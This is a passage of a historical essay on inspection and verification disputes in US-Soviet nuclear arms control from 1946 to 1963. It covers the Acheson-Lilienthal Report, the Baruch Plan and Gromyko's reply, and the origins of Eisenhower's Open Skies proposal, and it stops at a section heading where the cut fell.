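# Inspection disputes in nuclear arms control, 1946 to 1963, and what they suggest for agreements on AI

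## What did verifying an arms agreement mean in the early Cold War?

Between 1946 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently about abolishing nuclear weapons, cutting their armed forces and ending nuclear tests. Most of the talks ended without a treaty, and much of the argument was about who would inspect what, from where, and how early. The period begins in June 1946, when an American delegate presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy, and ends in October 1963, when the Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force. The treaty banned the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left them free to test underground. Proposals for international limits on advanced AI raise the same question of how one party would know that another was keeping its word.

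### The vocabulary of checking

Verification means judging, from all the evidence available, whether a party is keeping an agreement. Monitoring is narrower: it means collecting the observations on which that judgement rests. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, draws much the same line. A technician who keeps a seismograph running day and night and files its record of a tremor is monitoring. The officials who lay that record beside air samples, weather reports and the other government's explanation, and then decide whether somebody set off a bomb, are verifying. (Delegates of the period mostly said "control", a word loose enough to cover both of these and sometimes the running of nuclear plants as well.)

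Observations can come from inside the watched state or from outside it. An on-site inspection is a visit by outsiders to a place inside a state's territory to look for a violation. A few foreign specialists might travel to a valley where instruments had recorded an unexplained tremor and search it for a drill hole or traces of radioactive gas. A control post is a fixed station that records signals for a treaty, such as a seismograph hut in the Urals. Foreign technicians run the post, or it transmits its readings automatically. Remote detection means finding an activity from outside the state that carries it out, without that state's help. For example, an aircraft over the open Pacific can catch radioactive dust from a test in Central Asia by drawing air through a paper filter.

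The practical difference is that a control post or an inspection in the Urals needs Moscow's consent, whereas the aircraft over the Pacific needs no permission. Diplomats came to call the methods that require entry "intrusive" and the others "non-intrusive". *Verification*, the opening chapter of a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds this usage strange. It compares the watched state to a householder whose neighbours photograph his garden from the air, tap his telephone and question his guests. By the diplomats' standard, he has suffered no intrusion so long as nobody steps onto the property. That seems a fair complaint about the logic, but governments did treat physical entry differently, and most of the disputes in this period concerned entry.

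The same chapter breaks verification into steps: collecting data, processing it into readable form, analysing it, and deciding whether the event was a violation, how much it matters and what to do about it. SIPRI observes that people can agree fairly easily on what the evidence is but have far more trouble agreeing on what it means, so the process grows more political as it goes on.

Verification also has to deal with false alarms, which are innocent events that look like violations. In the test-ban talks, these were mostly earthquakes. Analysts can reduce false alarms by ignoring weak or ambiguous signals, but they will then miss some real violations. No instrument setting avoids this trade-off.

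Every method of verification could also reveal information unrelated to the treaty. SIPRI considers it virtually impossible to build a monitoring device that collects only evidence relevant to a treaty, and an inspector at a military base will also see equipment the treaty doesn't cover. Verification therefore uses much the same instruments as spying, and law and consent distinguish the two. The arms treaties of the 1970s gave satellite monitoring legal standing by forbidding the parties to interfere with each other's satellites. Negotiators before 1963 had no such rule to rely on.

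### Material and tests

Checkers had two main things to look for, the material that goes into a bomb and the explosion that proves a design.

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron strikes them and release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. States usually start with uranium ore. Less than one percent of natural uranium is fissile uranium-235, so a state may build a very large plant to concentrate it. It may instead put uranium in a reactor (a "pile" in documents of the 1940s), where some of it turns into plutonium. Chemists can then separate out the plutonium, and a few kilograms of it are enough for a bomb.

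A nuclear reactor, then called a pile, makes plutonium whether its owner wants electricity or weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American study of March 1946 reproduced by Atomic Archive, considered an agreement that would allow piles for heat and power but ban the use of their plutonium in bombs. It concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion if national governments still ran the plants and inspectors only policed them.

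Test explosions matter because designers cannot be sure from calculation alone how a new weapon will behave. In March 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll, produced an explosion of 15 megatons (equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT), more than double what the bomb's designers expected. Its fallout spread over more than 11,000 square kilometres and did much to start the public campaign against testing.

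Tests also brought large gains in yield. A stockpile history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes tests in the spring of 1948 of a "levitated" core, which hangs in a gap inside the bomb so that the surrounding metal is already moving fast when it hits the core. This raised the yield by 75 percent for the same quantity of fissile material, and the design was used from March 1949 in the Mark IV, the first mass-produced bomb.

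Based on the totals in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), the nine American bombs of 1946 averaged about 20 kilotons (20,000 tons of TNT) each. The 2,422 bombs of 1955 averaged about 1.2 megatons (1.2 million tons), some sixty times as much, and much of the increase came from the hydrogen bomb.

### What a successful cheat could gain

Nobody expected a perfect verification system. UNIDIR's test is whether a system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. The American standard, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), also requires enough time to respond and offset the threat. An imperfect system can still deter cheating, because a government cannot know in advance that it will get away with it. It also lets an honest government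 show that it is complying. But enemies demand stricter verification than friends do, and UNIDIR adds that they are also the least willing to let outsiders in.

"Militarily significant" has no fixed size. It depends on what everybody else has, and between 1946 and 1963 that changed enormously.

| Year | American warheads (official) | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | none |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
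| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 2,471 |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 4,238 |

The American figure for 1963 comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), and the earlier American figures come from the department's 1993 release. The Soviet figures are less reliable. They come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, note that Russia has released very little about the size of its stockpile, so outsiders have had to estimate it.

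Suppose that in 1946 every state had promised to have no atomic bombs, and one had secretly kept or built ten. It would have been the only nuclear power, with more bombs than the whole world had that year, and its victims would have had none with which to retaliate. Both sides feared being left without bombs against a rival that had them, since the American plan let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working.

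Ten hidden warheads in 1963 would have added about a quarter of one percent to the Soviet arsenal and less than a twentieth of one percent to the American one. By then the main gain from cheating on a test ban was a better weapon design, and contemporaries disagreed about how much that was worth. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the American hydrogen bomb, and Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in the 1950s that a ban would let the Soviet Union overtake the United States by testing in secret. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance, from the hydrogen bomb to smaller warheads, and that American superiority and its usefulness were both temporary. But he is describing an open arms race, and a lead gained by testing in secret while the other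 side kept to a ban might have lasted longer.

Large arsenals made cheating on a test ban less dangerous but complete disarmament harder to check. One percent of the American stockpile in 1963 was 281 warheads, more than the United States had in 1949. Even an inspectorate good enough to account for 99 percent of the weapons could have missed that many.

### A closed state and an open one

The Soviet Union had more to lose than the United States from mutual inspection on equal terms, because Washington would have learned much more than Moscow. The Soviet state controlled its press, kept foreigners out of much of its territory and published little about its forces, so an inspector who reached a Soviet base would have learned things that no outsider knew. American newspapers, congressional hearings and published budgets already contained much of what a Soviet inspector would have wanted to know.

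Soviet secrecy also had a direct military use. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a later chapter of the 1985 study, draws on documents about American war planning. According to the chapter, by 1955 the United States had all the weapons it needed to attack Soviet nuclear forces, and was held back mainly by a lack of accurate and complete target data. The Soviet Union had perhaps one warhead for every twelve American ones that year, and hiding their locations gave it some protection. Secrecy also made it possible to bluff. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed to have numerous intercontinental missiles, and American officials had to look for new ways to check his claim.

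SIPRI records that in 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission with extensive powers of inspection, which would begin work once states had destroyed their nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* therefore overstates Soviet opposition when it describes the rejection of international inspection "in any form" as established policy by 1955.

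American openness did not extend to the bomb itself. Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put American nuclear weapons in civilian hands, complained in a 1949 speech that only a few people knew whether the country had five bombs, or fifty, or five hundred. The country had 170, a figure the Department of Energy published in 1993. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints McMahon's remarks. William Colby, a former head of the Central Intelligence Agency, later doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

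### When to check, and what

American and Soviet delegates also disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. According to SIPRI, the Americans believed that promises to disarm were empty without assured control, while the Soviets believed that inspection without disarmament amounted to espionage. SIPRI considers both beliefs sincere. During the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the conference to people arguing over which mothballs would best preserve a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. SIPRI suggests an American might have replied that there is little point in shooting the bear before finding out whether the skin will keep.

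The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about what inspectors should check. In 1961 they agreed on a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks, and John McCloy, an adviser to President Kennedy, at once gave his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, the US interpretation. Inspectors would have to confirm both that the agreed reductions had been made and that the forces each side kept did not exceed the agreed levels. Zorin answered that his government favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments".

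Suppose a treaty had cut each side from 500 missiles to 300. Under the Soviet interpretation of verification, inspectors could watch the destruction of 200 missiles. Under the American interpretation, they would also have to check that only 300 remained, because a country could destroy 200 while hiding another 100. That would have meant searching the whole country, which would also have shown the inspectors where the permitted 300 were.

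### Timeline, June 1946 to October 1963

- 14 June 1946: Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for an international atomic authority. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presents a Soviet proposal that begins with a ban on the weapons.
- 1949: The Soviet Union explodes its first atomic bomb.
- 10 May 1955: The Soviet Union proposes a test ban as part of a wider disarmament package.
- July 1955: At a summit in Geneva President Eisenhower proposes "Open Skies", under which each side could photograph the other's territory from the air.
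- 4 July 1956: An American U-2 spy plane flies over Moscow and Leningrad for the first time.
- 14 June 1957: The Soviet Union offers a halt to testing for two or three years, with monitoring stations and no on-site inspections.
- October 1958: The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union open test-ban talks in Geneva.
- December 1959: Twelve states, the two superpowers among them, sign the Antarctic Treaty, which provides for on-site inspection.
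- 1 May 1960: A Soviet missile brings down a U-2, and the Paris summit, with a test ban on its agenda, collapses that month.
- 1961: The two governments issue their joint statement of disarmament principles. The Soviet Union tests a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded.
- 5 August 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow.
- 10 October 1963: The treaty enters into force.

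## How was the Baruch Plan meant to work, and why did it fail?

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to hand the dangerous parts of atomic energy, from uranium mines to weapons research, to a single international body. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He took most of the plan from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published that March.

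In December 1945 the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed to create the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, where Baruch later presented his plan. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet side accepted the American proposal except that it wanted the commission to answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union could block a decision there with its veto, whereas the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members leaned towards Washington. So the two governments were already at odds over the veto six months before Baruch spoke.

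James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, then asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to chair a committee on American policy, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. Their leader was David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied the physics. The others were Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne. They wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

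### The case against inspecting national plants

The consultants agreed unanimously that inspectors alone could not make national plants safe. Their reasons, given in the opening section that Atomic Archive reproduces, were more social than technical.

Inspection was technically difficult because peaceful and military nuclear work share most of their steps. An inspector could not object to a uranium plant itself, so he had to find out where its product went. Inspectors had to do this at every stage between the mine and the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They also had to know as much as the people they were inspecting. An inspector can't look for a process whose principle he has never heard of, and a government that meant to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating possible.

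The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. Such a plant concentrates uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. Besides reading meters and accounts, the inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would also see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else would.

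The consultants also doubted that good people would become inspectors. Inspectors who only policed would have a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and the consultants compared them with the agents who had enforced Prohibition. Each visit would amount to a public accusation of bad faith, and sooner or later somebody would threaten or bribe an inspector, or accuse a government of doing so. Worst of all, a government that suspected its neighbour of secretly building a bomb would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, even if the neighbour was innocent.

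Later experience partly supports this argument. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, oversees nuclear plants that it does not own, which is closer to the system the consultants rejected than to the one they proposed. But Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos, lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received help with peaceful nuclear work in the 1950s and later built nuclear weapons.

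### Ownership as an alarm

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every dangerous activity. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning either into a weapon. That covered uranium mining and refining, enrichment, plutonium reactors, the plants that extract plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do everything else under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine and running small research reactors.

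Ownership by the Authority was meant to expose violations early. If governments could legally mine uranium, inspectors would have to follow the ore for years to learn whether any of it went into bombs. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a national mine would be a violation from the day it opened, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report calls this a "red light". An illegal reactor or an attempt to interfere with one of the Authority's plants would give the same warning.

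A state that cheated would also have to hide every step of the work. If it needed a mine, a refinery, a reactor and a weapons laboratory, and had an independent 70 percent chance of hiding each one, it would hide all four only about 24 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher, since a state that is good at hiding a mine is probably good at hiding a laboratory, but the consultants were right that hiding all the steps is harder than hiding any one of them.

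The scheme still included some inspection. The Authority's geologists would survey for uranium and thorium and could return to any region as knowledge changed. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical help and would notice irregularities while there. If the Authority suspected a site outside these arrangements, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government concerned to let inspectors in. The consultants admitted that this last idea raised many questions. It resembles the on-site inspections that later negotiators fought over, but it was a small part of the plan.

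They also planned for the possibility that the system would collapse. The Authority would have no army to defend its plants against the countries where they stood, so it would spread plants and stockpiles among nations to keep what the consultants called a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize the ones on theirs, and all would begin an arms race from roughly equal positions. Other countries would also have time to respond before the government that broke the agreement could build a bomb. Baruch later estimated that a government which seized a working plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

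The mining monopoly might not have lasted long. The consultants believed that rich uranium deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, which would limit the areas needing control. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found enough uranium elsewhere to make control of the mines unworkable. The consultants had claimed only that their assumptions should hold for a decade or two, which was roughly right.

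### Denaturing

The plan let governments run some reactors of their own, and for this the consultants relied on an idea called denaturing. The Authority would mix bomb material with another isotope of the same element, which would spoil it as an explosive but leave it usable as reactor fuel. Isotopes of an element differ in atomic weight but behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry could not separate the mixture, and the Authority could lease it to national power stations. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from these safer reactors would require about another kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made their fuel, so national power stations could supply roughly half of all atomic power.

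Twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, corrected the public's idea of denaturing in April 1946. In a statement reproduced by Atomic Archive, they estimated that building separation plants and recovering enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or some months if the plants already existed. With certain materials, a denatured bomb would still explode, but with much less force. They concluded that denaturing would help within the larger system but could not provide safety alone. Baruch told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated it.

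In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies this episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call denaturing a highly speculative fix that history has not borne out. Without it, large national power reactors would have contained usable bomb material. The Authority would then have had to own nearly all atomic power or send inspectors into national plants, the arrangement the consultants had set out to avoid.

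### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch as American delegate in March 1946. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. In his speech on 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but changed the terms on which states would join it.

The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, but Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The treaty would fix penalties in advance for illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence.

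Baruch then proposed that no veto should protect a state that broke its promises about atomic weapons. Under the UN Charter, penalties needed the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the Soviet Union or the United States could have blocked its own punishment. He insisted that he was concerned with the veto only on this subject. He argued that if a seized plant could yield a bomb within a year, there would be no time for a long debate.

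Baruch also reduced the Authority's control over mining. He spoke of "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, let the form of control vary with the type of deposit, and asked for as little interference as possible with private business. Zaidi and Dafoe take this to mean that private industry would do the mining and refining. If so, a private mine would no longer be a warning sign in itself, and inspectors would again have to ask where the ore was going.

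It is harder to credit Baruch with the stages, the agreed order in which states would disclose, accept control and give up weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe list the initial survey of Soviet raw materials among the central elements of his plan, but the consultants had already called control of raw materials "the first job that the Authority must undertake". Baruch mostly made the end of the sequence explicit by specifying that the United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of the ones it had, only when the control system was operating and the punishments were in place. The consultants had left that timing to negotiation.

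His audience was warm in public. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were already criticising the veto clause in private as "unrealistic".

### Gromyko's reply and the end of the talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a three-page draft treaty, published by the United Nations as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper account from that month, states would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violators severely. Gromyko also proposed two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and one to see that states kept the agreement. Measures to ensure compliance would come only after the ban was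 in force.

Only the United States had atomic bombs to destroy, and it would have given up its handful within three months, before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union.

The Americans complained that this left punishment to each government's own courts. Gromyko denied it at a closed meeting on 31 July, saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. He added that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated" and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. Since he also insisted on keeping the veto, the Council could have punished the Soviet Union only with Soviet consent.

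| Plan | What outsiders could see | When | Who could block action against a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Uranium and thorium deposits everywhere, the Authority's own mines and plants, licensed national reactors, and suspicious sites if an international court agreed | Raw materials first; American plants and bombs at times to be negotiated | Left open |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Much the same, with some mining possibly in private hands | Raw materials among the first steps; American bombs given up once controls worked | No single state |
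| Gromyko, June 1946 | Not specified | After the ban came into force | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| Soviet proposals, 1947 | Whatever an international commission with extensive inspection powers asked to see | Once states had destroyed their weapons | Any permanent member, if the Soviet position of 1946 still held |

Neither government changed its position much in the following six months. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, but then attacked the plan, and Baruch personally, before the General Assembly. The same month a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that Moscow was not interested in the American proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

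The commission meanwhile drafted its findings. According to a Russian record of them in a telegram of 19 December 1946, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the commission judged that a ban would not be enough unless it was part of a treaty creating a full system of control. At the end of the month ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a refusal, since the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

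According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union proposed an inspection commission in 1947. If governments would still have owned the plants, as the emphasis on inspection suggests, the proposal was close to the scheme that Lilienthal's group had dismissed the year before. A Soviet delegate later complained to the General Assembly that the United States had led the opposition to the Soviet proposal. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan in 1948 but could not make the Soviet Union accept it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to a United Nations record of a later session, a supporter of the majority plan said that very few new elements had emerged since the previous October and that the Soviet side kept bringing back its old proposals.

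### Weighing the explanations

The veto took up more of the public argument than any other dispute, but it was probably the least important. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought Baruch had misunderstood it. Wallace argued in September 1946 that the question became meaningless once states had ratified a treaty, because if one of them broke it, the others could respond as they liked, up to declaring war. A Soviet veto in the Security Council could not have stopped American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon*, call the veto strategically irrelevant. They think Baruch had oversold the issue at home and could no longer compromise.

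The veto did matter somewhat to Moscow. Legal authority to punish the Soviet Union would have helped Washington gather allies to do so, and the vote of ten to none showed how a body without a veto was likely to divide. Still, an American retreat on the veto would not have rescued the plan. Gromyko had rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to the Department of Energy, and American officials who disagreed about the veto never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages.

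The evidence for Soviet fear of inspection is better. Sobolev's remark is direct, and Lindsay concluded from it that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept any inspection. But this was one private conversation, and only the American account of it survives in the Department of Energy's history. The 1947 offer is evidence against such a fear, but Moscow made it conditional on prior American disarmament, so nobody found out whether Soviet officials would have let inspectors in. The American plan also went well beyond inspection. Foreigners would have owned mines and plants on Soviet soil, chosen where to put new ones, and searched the country for ore. A government could refuse all that and still tolerate some visits, despite the risk that any visitor might bring home a list of targets.

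The order of the stages was a more serious obstacle, because each side's proposal made the other side take the risk first. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits early, while the United States would keep its bombs until late. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could abandon the process halfway, having learned a great deal and given up little. Wallace made the same complaint. He said the Russians held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

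The consultants had told their American readers that if the system broke down during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". That was a good argument to put to Congress, but Soviet officials could read it too. The consultants also believed that the schedule affected only whether other countries would accept the plan, not whether it would work. They were right about the engineering, but they left the hardest part of the bargain to the negotiators.

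A looser schedule was possible. The State Department's plan of December 1945 would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. When Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that month, Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back. Washington might have offered to stop making bombs the day Soviet territory opened to the Authority's geologists, which would have tested Soviet intentions far better than Baruch's speech did.

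Truman's government, however, didn't want to give up its bombs on any schedule that Moscow was likely to accept. It was demobilising its army quickly and saw the bomb as its answer to Soviet troops in Europe. It also overestimated its nuclear advantage, which made it less willing to give that advantage up. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a war plan of January 1946 that assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and they find that officials generally believed the Soviet Union to be many years from a bomb of its own. By the middle of 1946, on their account, the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and suggests that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start.

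Stalin's own bomb programme may have ruled out agreement before Baruch presented his plan. The Soviet Union sped up its work after Hiroshima, and the American embassy in Moscow thought that the Soviets would not abandon it. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* for the view that Moscow did not expect anyone to accept Gromyko's plan, and wanted propaganda and perhaps information about the American programme.

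The Soviet documents that have appeared since are consistent with this but don't quite prove it. Radchenko obtained a set of them from Stalin's personal papers, and David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. According to the introduction to the Digital Archive's collection, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on Holloway and others, write that Stalin made most decisions about atomic diplomacy himself and left his diplomats little freedom. Gromyko's arguments in committee are therefore weak evidence of what would have satisfied Moscow.

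Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that more than one cause was enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and that a single episode can't show what a different shock would have done. Oppenheimer came to a similar view sooner. Summerscales quotes him calling the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". In 1948 Oppenheimer wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was a most essential part of the explanation, but that Americans still had to ask why they had not succeeded.

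The verdict seems right, because removing any one cause leaves others in place. Without the veto clause, the two sides would still have disagreed over the stages. With a fairer schedule, Stalin would probably still have wanted a bomb. If Stalin had been willing to stop, Truman would still have had to give up his own bombs while Soviet divisions stood in central Europe. Better inspection would have eased some of these problems. If the consultants had trusted inspectors to watch national plants, they would not have needed to ask for foreign ownership of Soviet mines, and Washington would have had less reason to demand the uranium survey before it disarmed. The plan would then have demanded less of Moscow, though the evidence from Stalin's papers suggests he may not have wanted an agreement.

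## Why did Open Skies fail?

Open Skies was an American proposal of July 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union should photograph each other's territory from the air and exchange plans of their military bases. President Eisenhower presented it at a summit in Geneva, and Nikita Khrushchev rejected it that evening. The Soviet Union already had its own proposal under discussion, which called for observers at ports and railway junctions. Many of the Soviet terms had come from the West, and the American government was about to withdraw its support for them.

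### The Soviet plan of 10 May 1955

Stalin died in 1953, and in 1954 his successors stopped demanding a ban on nuclear weapons regardless of controls. They agreed to negotiate from a British and French plan of June 1954, under which states would cut their armies and give up nuclear weapons in stages. American, Soviet, British, French and Canadian delegates held the talks in private, in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission.

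*The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes Moscow briefly returning to its old position early in 1955. Then, on 10 May, the Soviet delegation accepted several Western terms at once. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would each keep between 1 and 1.5 million men, and Britain and France 650,000 each. The Soviet delegation also accepted the Anglo-French timing for nuclear disarmament and a single control body instead of the two it had wanted.

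The Soviet government admitted, too, that a state could hide nuclear weapons from any inspectors. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said that having controllers did not guarantee control. By 1955 the nuclear powers had been making bomb material for years, and only they knew how much. Inspectors arriving in 1956 could have counted what officials showed them, but those officials could have hidden a few kilograms of plutonium in a cupboard.

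The Soviet plan therefore focused on armies. Observers would staff control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, and report dangerous concentrations of troops. This might have worked well against an invasion like Germany's in 1941, because an armoured division needs dozens of trains, which have to pass through junctions. It would probably have worked less well against a nuclear attack, because a bomb can travel in one lorry or stay where it is until somebody loads it onto an aircraft.

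According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told Khrushchev at Geneva that he thought the posts would take too many inspectors. Khrushchev replied that they were meant to reveal any forward movement of armies. Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. The Americans worried more about bombers, which could reach their targets within hours even if an observer saw them take off.

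The two sides also promised inspectors "unrestricted access" but meant different things by it. The Western text let inspectors enter any place they needed to see for their work. The Soviet text let them into establishments that the governments had specified beforehand, and only within the limits of their supervisory functions. Under the May plan, even that access would begin only in the second stage, after a first stage with only the fixed posts. The plan also required states to close all their foreign bases within two years, and it left punishment to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

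Western delegates were still pleased. Jules Moch of France said the Soviet proposal looked "too good to be true", and James Wadsworth of the United States was glad that Moscow had accepted so many Western ideas. But the Western governments had invited the Soviet leaders to a summit that same day, and they adjourned the subcommittee on 18 May over Soviet objections.

The subcommittee met again at the end of August. On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the summit. The United States no longer supported a set of Western terms that the Soviet Union had accepted. In March 1956 the Western powers again proposed limits on armies, but they raised the limit for the largest powers to 2.5 million men.

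Washington had a reasonable basis for second thoughts. Eisenhower said at Geneva that nobody had found an inspection method that could make certain a state had eliminated its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet government had said much the same in May. The two governments agreed about the problem but still disagreed, as they had in 1946, about whether disarmament or inspection should come first. In November, Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, defended the Western side on similar grounds, saying that the West had always made its suggestions conditional on effective control and that Moscow had not yet accepted any (UK Parliament, 1955).

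Another reason, which American officials did not give in public, was that some of them did not want to disarm much. In a *Memorandum of a Conversation* of 30 December, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (1955) records a dinner at which Stassen told him that substantial disarmament would not really be in the American interest. Stassen's group thought it best to stabilise forces at about their present level, because the Soviet Union could rearm faster. Dulles answered that they could not go on much longer "pretending" to favour reductions while finding excuses to avoid them. This is one private conversation, but Dulles wrote it down himself the next day, and it fits what the American delegation had been doing since the summer.

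### From Quantico to Geneva

The aerial plan came from outside the State Department. In June 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, another of Eisenhower's special assistants, gathered a panel of experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia to think about the summit. According to *Open Skies* (Boulden 1990), the panel thought the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but might lose its lead over the next five years, so it needed to know soon whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. The panel thought that asking the Soviet Union to accept intrusive inspection would be a good test, and that if Moscow refused, the United States could spend heavily to stay ahead.

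Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested inspection from the air, an idea he had heard at a meeting on arms control. In its report of 10 June, the panel recommended an agreement on mutual inspection of military installations, with no limits on weapons until the two sides had some experience of inspecting. It also recommended a convention that would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes. Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, complained that unrealistic proposals cancelled out most of the report's good points.

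Dulles disliked the source of the advice. In a *Memorandum of a Conversation* of 12 July, Dulles (1955) describes how Rockefeller brought him a booklet for the President called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles told Rockefeller that he did not intend to be Secretary of State under a President who took his foreign policy from private advisers. Boulden adds that Dulles also feared a proposal made for its immediate effect, which the country might later regret.

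Rockefeller waited in Paris during the summit's first days and won over the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the deputy secretary of defense. The group met Eisenhower in Geneva on the evening of 20 July. Livingston Merchant, a State Department official, recalled that nobody argued against the proposal and that the most serious debate was over whether Eisenhower should present it alone or as part of a longer speech on disarmament (quoted by the State Department, 1955). Boulden writes that Dulles came to support the idea because it offered "drama and substance" at no risk to the United States. Those at the meeting agreed to hide the plan from the British, the French and the rest of the American delegation.

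### The offer and the refusal

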